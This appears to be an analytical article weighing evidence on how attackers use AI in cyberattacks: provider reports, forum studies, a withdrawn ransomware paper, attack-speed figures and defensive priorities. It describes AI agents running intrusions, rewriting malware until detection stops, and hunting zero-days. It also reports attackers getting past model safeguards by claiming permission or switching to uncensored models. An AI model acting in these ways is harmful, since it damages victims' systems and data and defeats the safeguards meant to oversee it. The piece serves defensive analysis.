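Google and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each see only what attackers type into that company's models, so neither can see what an attacker types into a model on a private machine. Requests sent from a stolen account seem to come from a legitimate customer.

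Investigators such as Mandiant see what an attacker left on the victim's systems. This sometimes reveals that the attacker used AI, as when APT28's malware called a language model while it ran. More often it doesn't, because a script written by a chatbot runs the same commands as one written by a person, and an attacker who uses AI to research a target beforehand may leave no trace of that in the victim's network.

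It is especially hard to tell whether attackers used AI to write a phishing email. Hassold said that Microsoft does not see much AI "within the attack itself", as far as analysts can measure. Analysts assume that attackers write emails with chatbots, but good English doesn't prove it, because well-written phishing emails existed for decades before ChatGPT. Defenders also have little need to find out, because they can detect a malicious email by other signs, such as the servers behind it. Chloé Messdaghi, who works on AI governance and appeared in the same episode, said that analysts can make a good guess about AI use but sometimes lack solid proof.

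These remarks are weak evidence against Google's assumption. Hassold expects attackers to use AI mainly to research targets before an attack and to sort through stolen data afterwards, and defenders see little of either activity.

Investigators could learn little about how many attackers use AI by counting break-ins. Suppose Mandiant investigated 100 break-ins by different attackers and found clear signs of AI in 15. The share of these attackers who used AI could be anything from 15 to 100 percent, because the other 85 may have used it without leaving clear signs. Better forensic work could raise the minimum, but investigators could lower the maximum only by showing that particular attackers did not use AI, which would take access to their computers and probably their phones.

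Even with that kind of access, no one could show that all attackers use AI. If 3 percent of attackers did not use AI, a random sample of 100 would still have about a 5 percent chance of containing only AI users.

### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published the largest set of cases of any model provider. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's requests to Claude with entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

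The study cannot show what share of attackers use AI, because it includes only attackers whose Claude accounts were banned. Anthropic could have banned the same 832 accounts whether there were 1,000 attackers in the world or 100,000. Guru and colleagues also treat each account as one actor, although one person can open several accounts and a group can share one.

The sample is better evidence of how attackers use AI. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) sought help developing attack capabilities, and nearly all of those were writing malware. Only 54 (6.5 percent) used Claude for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Most of these attackers therefore used AI to prepare, and did relatively little with it after breaking in.

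Google reported milder uses in May, most commonly research and troubleshooting. The difference probably comes from how Anthropic chose its cases. Guru and colleagues included only accounts with enough detail about malicious activity to match against the catalogue. Someone who asked Claude to correct the grammar in one phishing email would be unlikely to qualify, but would count as an AI user under Hultquist's statement. The study therefore provides the least evidence about light users, and the claim that all attackers use AI depends on counting them.

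Its most striking result is that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the second. Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and evasion, up to 35 for how far the model could enable the harm, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this. Anthropic's staff may have got better at finding serious attackers or documenting what they did. The score also depends partly on the model, so a more capable Claude might raise it even if attackers asked for the same things. And if many accounts were just below the threshold for medium risk, a small increase in their scores would have moved many of them above it.

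There is some evidence that attackers' behaviour did change. Requests related to finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9 percent, while requests for developing attack capabilities fell by 12 percent. These changes are small compared with the jump in the risk figure, and the median account used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The attackers Anthropic caught probably did move towards riskier work, but by less than the risk figure suggests. The study also concludes that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but the risk figure is no evidence of this, because the riskier share of banned accounts can rise whether the total grows or shrinks.

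A count of techniques also doesn't measure how much of an attack the AI carries out. The highest-scoring account belonged to the Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. The campaign stood out because its operators had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it choose many of the steps.

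Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual survey of security incidents, includes 11 months of Anthropic's data. A percentage of "AI-enabled actors" in the report may therefore refer to people banned from Claude rather than to attackers in general.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, found a way around some of these limits. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini log the user's prompts on the user's own computer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!*, analysed a collection of these logs from attackers' machines. Such logs can show use of several companies' models, which no single provider could see.

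In one case, an attacker gave up on a model with safeguards and switched to an uncensored one, which completed the task. The first model's provider might have counted this as a success for its safeguards. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) adds that some attackers seemed to be using companies' compromised AI accounts and access tokens. Both findings suggest that providers undercount attackers who use AI, which somewhat supports Hultquist's claim.

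But Talos's collection also leaves out people who don't use AI, since they leave no prompt logs. Talos obtained the logs because attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Axios reports, so careful attackers are probably underrepresented. Some of the people in the collection may not be threat actors, because one of the three kinds of activity Biasini describes is vulnerability research and bug bounty work, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. The other two are using AI to write malicious software and using it to run criminal operations at a larger scale.

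The logs are more useful for testing whether attackers benefit, which is the second half of Hultquist's claim. Biasini found that the benefit depended largely on skill. Experienced attackers built sophisticated tools, while novices got programs that worked but had limited functions, and could do little to improve them.

One French-speaking attacker, whom Talos took to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to turn public information about a flaw called React2Shell into an automated system for stealing credentials. The system scanned 9,180 machines and collected credentials and source code from 54 of them, about 0.6 percent. This attacker clearly benefited from AI despite the low success rate, but the phrase "in some capacity" also covers a novice whose malware hardly works and who may have gained nothing from using AI.

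### What criminals say on forums

Criminal forums include members who don't use AI, so they might seem a better place to estimate the share of attackers who do. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including the names of chatbots and the word "deepfake", and found at least one in 1,102 posts and comments, or 0.30 percent. The hacking community had the highest rate, at 1.04 percent. The communities for defrauding banks and laundering money had eight mentions in total.

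AI appears in at most about one message in a hundred in the communities where members share knowledge, so it is strange that Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" them. The low figure does not show that few criminals use AI, because it measures only what people write about. A fraudster who has ChatGPT translate a message has little reason to mention it. The data also start in 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT's release. The monthly number of AI mentions rose about twentyfold after that release, so interest has grown from a very low base.

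*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) examines far more of what criminals say about using AI. The researchers started with 97,895 discussion threads from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched AI-related search terms. A language model flagged 2,603 of these as being about coding or hacking with AI, and about 80 percent of the flagged threads were relevant. The researchers analysed these along with 600 randomly sampled threads, and one researcher read more than 20,000 further discussions.

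Up to the end of 2025, they found patchy use of AI and little disruption. Programmers with some skill saved time on ordinary tasks, such as checking errors. Novices gained little, because forums already offered working, ready-made attack scripts. AI made more difference to bulk schemes with low returns, including spam websites, social media bots and romance scams.

When the researchers added data up to July 2026, they found that forum members had begun in January to adopt Claude on a large scale for "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. This is probably the best evidence from outside the AI companies for the first half of Hultquist's sentence, although it shows a rise in use, not the share of attackers who use AI. Hassold's remarks are now dated, because they came out just as this change was beginning.

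The forums contain less evidence for the second half. Members often announced that they had finished a program with AI's help, then complained that they could not make money from it. Hughes and colleagues advise policymakers not to panic. They argue that if AI had greatly improved hacking, criminals would be selling tools and guides based on it, as they did with earlier innovations.

This argument is fairly convincing for the small-time criminals who use open forums. It is weaker for skilled groups that would rather keep a good method secret. The researchers acknowledge that they could not see invitation-only groups or larger actors. They also point out that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend.

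Hughes and colleagues disagree with Talos about safeguards. They conclude that safeguards slow criminals down, and forum members complained that tricks for getting around a model's restrictions often stopped working within days. In Talos's logs, a simple claim to have permission was usually enough to get past them. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. An attacker who gives up after a few refusals leaves a short log or none, while one who gets past them leaves a long record of malicious work. If safeguards do make some criminals give up, a collection of attackers' logs is unlikely to include many of them.

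### The ransomware paper that MIT Sloan withdrew

*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, an April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, attributed 80.83 percent of ransomware attacks to threat actors who use AI. The paper came from a cybersecurity research group at the MIT Sloan School of Management. Two of its four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells security products.

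The paper covered 2,811 ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. It labelled certain criminal groups "AI-enabled" and counted all 2,272 of their attacks. If a group had once used a chatbot to draft a ransom note, the paper would have counted all of that group's attacks, including those in which AI played no part.

The paper refers to "numerous" AI-enabled groups, but the eight it lists with their totals account for all 2,272 attacks, so the result depends on whether those eight were labeled correctly. LockBit alone had 815 attacks. If it were not labeled AI-enabled, the share would fall from 81 to 52 percent.

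Some of the labels rested on weak evidence. For Akira, with 314 attacks, the paper cites an article whose headline describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025". A forecast about 2025 is not evidence of what Akira did in the two years before. The paper has a more relevant source for FunkSec, a report by the security company Check Point on the group's alleged use of AI, but FunkSec had only 74 attacks.

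The claim also became stronger as people repeated it, starting in the paper itself. Its statistics section attributes the attacks to threat actors "utilizing AI", while its summary says that AI "drives" 80 percent of attacks. By September, Sivesind (2025) was reporting in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had "powered" the attacks and that attackers no longer relied on manual work.

Security researchers then publicly criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*, and said that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him as saying that incident responders still find the classic causes, such as stolen credentials and unpatched devices. Those causes don't show whether attackers used AI, because an attacker can find or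 use a stolen password with or without it.

Hutchins, the researcher who disputes talk of machine speed, objected that the paper counted groups known to use AI "for anything in any capacity". He added that it never explained how it identified those groups, and that some of them had disappeared before 2023. He said he had personally tracked many of the groups and could testify that they did not use AI. His testimony is good evidence that AI was not central to their attacks. But he could hardly know whether any member had ever asked a chatbot for a translation, so with such a broad definition, his denial is as hard to prove as the paper's claim.

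By November 2025, MIT Sloan had taken the paper down and posted a note saying it was being updated after recent reviews. The school also removed references to the paper from Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, an article on its website. Siegel told reporters that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies can prepare. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* noted a possible conflict of interest, since Safe Security was funding the collaboration and two MIT professors sat on the company's board.

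Google's assumption has better support than the paper's claim, because Google has records of particular groups using Gemini and Hultquist gave no percentage. But "in some capacity" is almost the definition that Hutchins mocked, and a journalist could easily repeat the paper's mistake by taking "every attacker uses AI for something" to mean "AI drives every attack".

### When the assumption is worth making anyway

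As planning advice, Google's assumption only has to cost less than being unprepared.

A hypothetical hospital has a 10 percent chance of a serious break-in each year (all the figures here are invented). An intruder who works at human speed costs it $2 million, because staff have time to limit the damage, while one with fast AI agents costs it $5 million. Software that contains intrusions automatically costs $60,000 a year and would reduce the $5 million loss to $2 million.

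The software pays for itself if its yearly cost is less than *r* × *p* × *S*, where *r* is the chance of a break-in in a given year, *p* is the share of intruders who use fast agents, and *S* is the loss the software prevents when one of them gets in. If every intruder used fast agents, the software would save an expected 10 percent of $3 million, or $300,000 a year. The hospital would break even if only one intruder in five used them, so it can justify buying the software without knowing whether all attackers do.

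The answer may change if the hospital can afford only one improvement. Suppose it could instead spend the same $60,000 on hardware security keys for its staff, which would cut the chance of a break-in from 10 to 6 percent whatever tools the intruder uses.

| Share of intruders with fast agents | Yearly saving from automatic containment | Yearly saving from hardware keys |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $30,000 | $92,000 |
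| 20% | $60,000 | $104,000 |
| 50% | $150,000 | $140,000 |
| 100% | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The keys are the better purchase unless more than about 44 percent of intruders have agents that outrun the hospital's staff. A hospital that took "all threat actors are using AI" as that share would read the bottom row and choose containment, but Hultquist's statement doesn't measure how many intruders have such agents. Everyone in Anthropic's sample used AI, yet only 6.5 percent used it to move through a victim's network. That percentage is not an estimate for attackers in general, but it shows how much larger the share using AI can be than the share using it in a particular way.

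False alarms also add to the cost of assuming the worst. If the software wrongly shut down a hospital system once a year, at a cost of $50,000, the hospital's break-even share would rise from 20 percent to about 37 percent.

The planning argument therefore fails when a measure is expensive, helps only against fast agents, and takes money from another measure that would stop more break-ins.

The assumption that all attackers use AI also fails for questions that aren't about planning. A government that wants to know whether restrictions on AI models reduce crime has to compare attackers who use AI with attackers who don't. It cannot do that if it assumes that the second group is empty.

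## Whether AI makes attacks too fast for current defences

Automatic containment is worth paying for only if a company's staff would be too slow without it. Google's main evidence that they would be too slow is the six-hour campaign. Several other companies also published attack times in 2026, and the figures range from 31 seconds to 72 hours, largely because they measure different things.

### What each clock measures

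Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes a ransomware attack that took less than ten hours. Unit 42 is the part of the security company Palo Alto Networks that investigates break-ins. The attack had a real victim, and the attacker told Unit 42 about the AI agents involved during ransom negotiations, although eSecurity Planet called the attack "simulated" in its article on Google's September report.

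The 31-second figure comes from Sysdig, which investigated an extortion attack on a company's database and named the attacker JadePuffer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives times for break-ins by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it.

| Attack | Time | Clock starts | Clock stops |
|---|---|---|---|
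| Google's six-hour campaign | Under 6 hours | After the break-in | Agents have collected thousands of credentials |
| Unit 42's ransomware case | Under 10 hours | At the break-in | Attacker is running AI models on the victim's cloud account |
| JadePuffer | 31 seconds | An administrator login fails | The agent runs a working fix |
| ShinyHunters affiliate, cloud takeover | About 3 hours | Attacker has one stolen token | Attacker controls the victim's whole cloud environment |
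| ShinyHunters affiliate, token theft | About 34 hours | Probably when the copying began | Attacker has over 2,100 sets of login tokens |

None of these times includes preparation, such as writing the agents' instructions.

The 31-second figure for JadePuffer covers a single repair. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, the agent worked out why a login had failed, wrote a correction and ran it in that time. SC Media adds that the agent was trying to create a hidden administrator account on a server. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* says the agent "rewrote exploit code", which readers could take to mean that it invented a new attack in 31 seconds.

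Faster repairs can still save hours over a whole attack. If an attack runs into 20 errors and a person needs 15 minutes to fix each one, the repairs take five hours. At 31 seconds each, they take about ten minutes.

The ten-hour figure covers much more of an attack. The attacker got in through a publicly accessible API (an interface for other programs), and an agent mapped the company's internal systems. Other agents searched the company's code for access tokens left in it. The attacker used these to get into the system that stored administrator credentials, then used the company's build system to steal keys to its cloud account. None of this required a new kind of flaw. The attacker also had an agent leave the company an 80-page report on its security.

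Unit 42 estimates that people would have needed about two weeks for the same work, which would make the agents about 34 times faster in elapsed time. But people working 40-hour weeks would put in only 80 hours in that time, so the agents were perhaps eight times faster per hour worked. The rest of the gain came from working through nights and weekends. The two-week figure is only an estimate, from a company that sells protection against AI attacks. Axios reports a similar comparison by the security company Sygnia, in which a lone attacker did weeks of work in 72 hours.

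### How fast attacks were before agents

Some attackers were already faster than this in 2025. CSO Online's *Cyber attacks enabled by basic failings, Palo Alto analysis finds* (2026) covers 750 incidents that Palo Alto's Unit 42 investigated. In the fastest, attackers went from first access to stealing data in 72 minutes, down from nearly five hours in an earlier year. Copying the first useful files takes less work than taking over a network, so the comparison doesn't show that people are faster than agents at the same task. Some of the 72-minute attackers may also have used AI, which Palo Alto thinks is speeding attacks up.

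*M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual review of the break-ins it investigates (Kutscher, 2026), looks at cases in which one criminal group breaks in and hands its access to another, which may then install ransomware. The median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

The hand-off takes 22 seconds because criminals have changed how they work together, not because a machine does it. The group that breaks in now often installs its partner's malware during the break-in, which leaves hardly anything to hand over, so the figure doesn't measure how fast anyone hacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations involved such a hand-off.

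Kutscher, who runs Mandiant's consulting business, does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". If he is right, criminals became very fast mostly without AI, and AI agents are not yet faster than the fastest criminals.

AI's bigger effect is probably that it lets less capable attackers work quickly. Anthropic writes that lone criminals and a single political activist sustained campaigns against many victims, which would have taken several skilled people a year earlier. Fast amateurs may now attack companies that fast, experienced gangs seldom targeted. Anthropic chose its cases for being notable, so how often this happens is unknown.

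### How long defenders take

Mandiant measures dwell time, which is how long an intruder is inside a network before anyone detects the break-in. The median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 days in 2025. The 2025 median is 56 times as long as the six-hour campaign.

The comparison is less bad than it looks. Mandiant attributes the rise largely to espionage and to North Koreans in remote jobs, for which the median was 122 days. These intruders want to stay hidden and are often in no hurry. A company that catches an intruder within an hour may never need to call Mandiant, so the figures probably leave out the quickest defenders.

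Dwell time can also fall because attackers reveal themselves sooner. If an extortionist steals the data in six hours and sends a ransom demand the next morning, the dwell time is about a day. If more attackers did this, the median would fall even though victims were no faster at detecting intrusions.

Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52 percent of the 2025 cases, up from 43 percent in 2024. In the rest, someone else told them, presumably the attacker in some cases. This weakens the argument for automatic response, because software that disables an account one second after an alert doesn't help if there is no alert. Many companies would therefore gain more from noticing intrusions sooner than from reacting to alerts faster.

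### An example of containment

This invented example shows how much the attacker's speed matters once a company notices the attack. Suppose agents steal 6,000 credentials over six hours, at a steady 1,000 an hour. The table shows how many they have by the time the company contains the attack, and how many they would have if the same theft took only three hours, or three days, as it might for a human team.

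| Containment after the theft begins | Theft takes 72 hours | Theft takes 6 hours | Theft takes 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 42 stolen | 500 stolen | 1,000 stolen |
| 2 hours | 167 stolen | 2,000 stolen | 4,000 stolen |
| 8 hours | 667 stolen | 6,000 stolen | 6,000 stolen |

A company that takes eight hours to respond loses 11 percent of the credentials to the human team, but all of them to the AI agents, which finish in six hours. This is the best argument that AI makes current defences too slow, since the same eight-hour response goes from reasonably good to useless.

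Stopping the six-hour theft within two hours of its start still saves two-thirds of the credentials, and a team of people can manage that if somebody is on duty. But if the first alert comes after 90 minutes, the staff have only half an hour to read it, decide what to do and act.

Real thefts are less even than this. Agents may have nearly everything by the time the alert arrives if they find a large password store in the first ten minutes, or almost nothing if they spend two hours fixing errors. The number stolen is also a poor measure of harm, because one administrator's key can be worth more than thousands of ordinary passwords.

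### Why other companies remain exposed

When a breached company revokes its own tokens and shuts down the affected machines, it stops further theft, but the attacker still has copies of the credentials already stolen. In the six-hour campaign, those credentials belonged to people and organisations other than the owner of the breached cloud account, so the owner could not cancel them. If the owner in the example stopped the theft after two hours, the attacker would still have 2,000 credentials, and most would probably still work.

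Each of the other organisations is at risk from when its credential is stolen until it cancels that credential. But first the breached company has to work out from its records whose credentials the agents took, find someone to tell at each organisation, and convince that person that the warning is genuine. Meanwhile, a system like Recon can test the stolen credentials as they arrive.

Anthropic's cases suggest that attackers can use stolen keys for weeks, which leaves them little need to be fast. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key to an AI service for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, and a political activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

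Cancelling the stolen credential may also come too late, because Anthropic found that attackers used working credentials to create new ones.

A ShinyHunters affiliate broke into one software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. Those customers could not make the provider respond faster and could only have limited the damage beforehand, for example by giving it less access to their data.

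### How people and agents divide the work

Anthropic's September report covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the hacking operations in the report, AI carried out or coordinated the attack. People chose the targets and reviewed what the AI agents stole.

AI agents also helped one group replace detected malware quickly, a kind of speed that the six-hour figure does not capture. The Russian espionage group, which public reporting links to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, had agents check whether security products recognised its malware. When one did, the agents altered and rebuilt the malware until it passed, then put it back into use. The group's members mostly refined the agents' instructions.

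Security companies can normally slow an attacker down by publishing a rule that recognises the attacker's malware, because someone then has to rewrite the malware. If AI agents do the rewriting, the rule gains defenders less time. Anthropic says attackers can now rewrite malware faster than defenders can respond, "at least in theory". The problem is worst for defences that look for known malware. A rule that looks for behaviour, such as one account reading hundreds of passwords, should last longer because the attacker still needs to do the same things after the malware is rewritten.

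In another case, a Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents search for flaws around the clock, including while its members were away. A lead agent divided the work among other agents, and saved records let each session continue where the last had stopped. One search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a month. The agents tested their exploits on copies in the group's lab. Separately, the group tried to exploit the same kinds of equipment at government organisations.

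People were still involved at important points in these operations, but this does not necessarily give defenders more time. If a person chooses the target on Monday and reads the stolen files on Friday, the agents can do everything in between at their own speed.

### What Google reported in November

In its November edition, Google reported that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time", as Markovic quotes it.

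The evidence came from a server that an attacker had left exposed. It held a system called exploit_agent, which was connected to several AI models. The system compared the code of popular web applications before and after a patch, worked out which flaw the patch had fixed, then wrote and ran an exploit. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so it shows an attacker where to look. Comments in a configuration file were in Russian, and data from victims suggested the attacker was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

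"For the first time" can only refer to what Google had seen. Anthropic's September report already described a Russian-speaking criminal whose AI agents tested live websites for flaws and exploited them without supervision.

Google's September report had set several limits on what attackers could do, and the November report affects them differently:

- Fully autonomous attack pipelines: SiliconANGLE's version, that Google had seen none, no longer holds for finding and exploiting patched flaws.
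- Pipelines that discover zero-days and exploit them against real targets: this limit remains, because exploit_agent starts from a published patch.
- A whole attack with no human involvement: this limit probably remains. The Hill reported that Google places current attacks at "Stage 5", in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one human operator is involved.
- New hacking techniques: Google still reports none, and says that attackers rely on stolen credentials and unpatched systems as before.

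Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells (small programs that let an attacker control a website), but the coverage doesn't establish whether an agent or a person ran them. One of the Russian comments called the system a "pilot", so it may have been a trial.

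Kidwai (2026), in *Google Issues Ominous Warning*, puts a count of zero-days under a heading about the growing number of AI attacks. Otto puts the count at 22 exploited zero-days in August, against 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well explain part of this large increase, but the count includes exploited flaws whether or not attackers used AI.

Agents had also become easier to get. Markovic reports an FBI alert of 13 November about ARTEX, a free tool that uses AI agents to test a network's defences. Attackers had been using it against organisations in finance, healthcare, energy and other sectors since at least August. Kidwai says the user supplies a target and an objective, and a planning agent distributes the work. If something blocks the agents, they change their IP address and try again. Google also found several groups, including suspected Chinese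 spies, using similar tools.

It is unclear how much exploit_agent shortens the time defenders have, because nobody reported how long it took to turn a patch into a working exploit. Attackers were already exploiting many flaws before a patch was available. Kutscher estimates that in 2025 exploitation began on average seven days before the patch came out, though a few flaws exploited for months beforehand would skew that average. A tool like exploit_agent matters most for flaws that nobody was attacking until the patch revealed them. Companies used to have some time to install those patches, and they may now have much less.

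### How Google's advice changed

By the end of October, Google had widened its advice on stolen tokens and poisoned packages to include "machine-speed intrusions". In November, Hultquist said defenders would have to "embrace agentic defense" instead of relying on manual effort, or risk falling behind, according to The Hill.

He had called for automation in January, so the change is mainly in emphasis. It also brings the advice closer to AI Threat Defense, the product Google promoted alongside the November report.

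The exploit_agent case is a reason to patch faster, but companies don't need AI to do so. Ordinary automatic updates would protect them from an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch. Agents could help when a patch is hard to install, for example because a company has to change its own code first. The case also makes it more important to exempt urgent security fixes from the 24-hour cooldown.

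### Mistakes that help defenders

Fast attackers are often careless. Google says that the tools it saw in November "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traffic and code that make them easier to catch. Unit 42 lists several signs: bursts of requests, several logins at once, rapid switches between rejected and accepted requests, and accounts that suddenly start using AI models. It also found structured text files that the agents used to pass information to each other. An analyst who knows these signs may recognise an attack while it is still under way.

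Other mistakes help investigators more than victims. Google learned about Recon and exploit_agent because their owners left servers exposed. Anthropic describes a French-speaking ShinyHunters affiliate who revealed the address of a server used in the attacks and several access tokens for messaging bots. Axios reports that some attackers leave their AI prompts in their malware. Such mistakes can expose a whole operation, but often only after the attackers have taken a lot of data.

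Aaron Walton of the security company Expel told Axios that the AI may have made up the bitcoin address in the JadePuffer attack, and that the victim's data could not be recovered. A ransom payment might therefore never have reached the attacker, and it would not have restored the victim's data.

Faulty exploits can even make defenders' work harder, because security teams have to separate them from the ones that work. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language that many websites use, patched two flaws. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most did not work and that AI had probably written them.

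The known cases probably make AI-assisted attackers look more careless than they are, because an attacker who leaves a server exposed is more likely to end up in a report. The Russian espionage group in Anthropic's report was quite careful, using agents specifically to avoid detection and suppressing read receipts on WhatsApp accounts it had taken over so the owners would not notice. Google expects attackers' tools to become stealthier. Defenders should take advantage of attackers' mistakes, but relying on them to continue would be risky.

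### Which measures depend on reaction time

The measures that Google was recommending by September differ in how much an attacker's speed weakens them.

| When the measure works | Measures |
|---|---|
| Before the attack, whatever its speed | Hardware security keys, least privilege, the 24-hour cooldown, disabled install scripts, approved lists of packages for coding assistants, limits on outgoing connections |
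| Automatically, if the attacker is slow enough | Tokens that expire, build machines that the company erases after each job |
| Only after someone or something reacts | Alerts, central logging, lists of software components, response plans, revoking credentials, isolating machines |

The fast attacks of 2026 are a good reason to start with the measures in the top row. In the ten-hour breach, the attacker tried to plant backdoors in the files that set up the company's cloud systems. Branch protection, a setting that blocks unapproved changes to code, stopped this without anyone having to notice. The agents also relied on tokens that programmers had left in the company's code, and removing those tokens or limiting their access would have made the attack harder. JadePuffer got in through a flaw that had been public since 2025, so an up-to-date system would have kept it out no matter how quickly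 the agent could fix its own errors.

Outside analysts drew a similar conclusion from the ten-hour breach. In eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours* (2026), Sakshi Grover of the research company IDC says that companies may not need a new threat model but do need to work to "a new clock". Andy Piazza, a senior director at Unit 42, does not think AI-assisted attacks require defenders to redesign their strategy yet. His company sells a product for such attacks, which makes his restraint more convincing.

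Prevention will sometimes fail, and then the measures in the bottom row have to work within hours or less. Companies can speed up some of these measures without AI. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent, because a minor infection may mean that a second criminal group already has its tools in place. Teams can also prepare the commands that revoke a token or isolate a machine, so that staff don't have to work them out during an attack.

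Unit 42 recommends automated playbooks that revoke credentials, end login sessions, freeze build systems and isolate cloud accounts all at once. The timing matters because the agents in the ten-hour breach had set up several ways back in, including login keys, cloud identities and settings that restarted their programs. If staff remove these one by one over an afternoon, an agent that still has one may restore the others.
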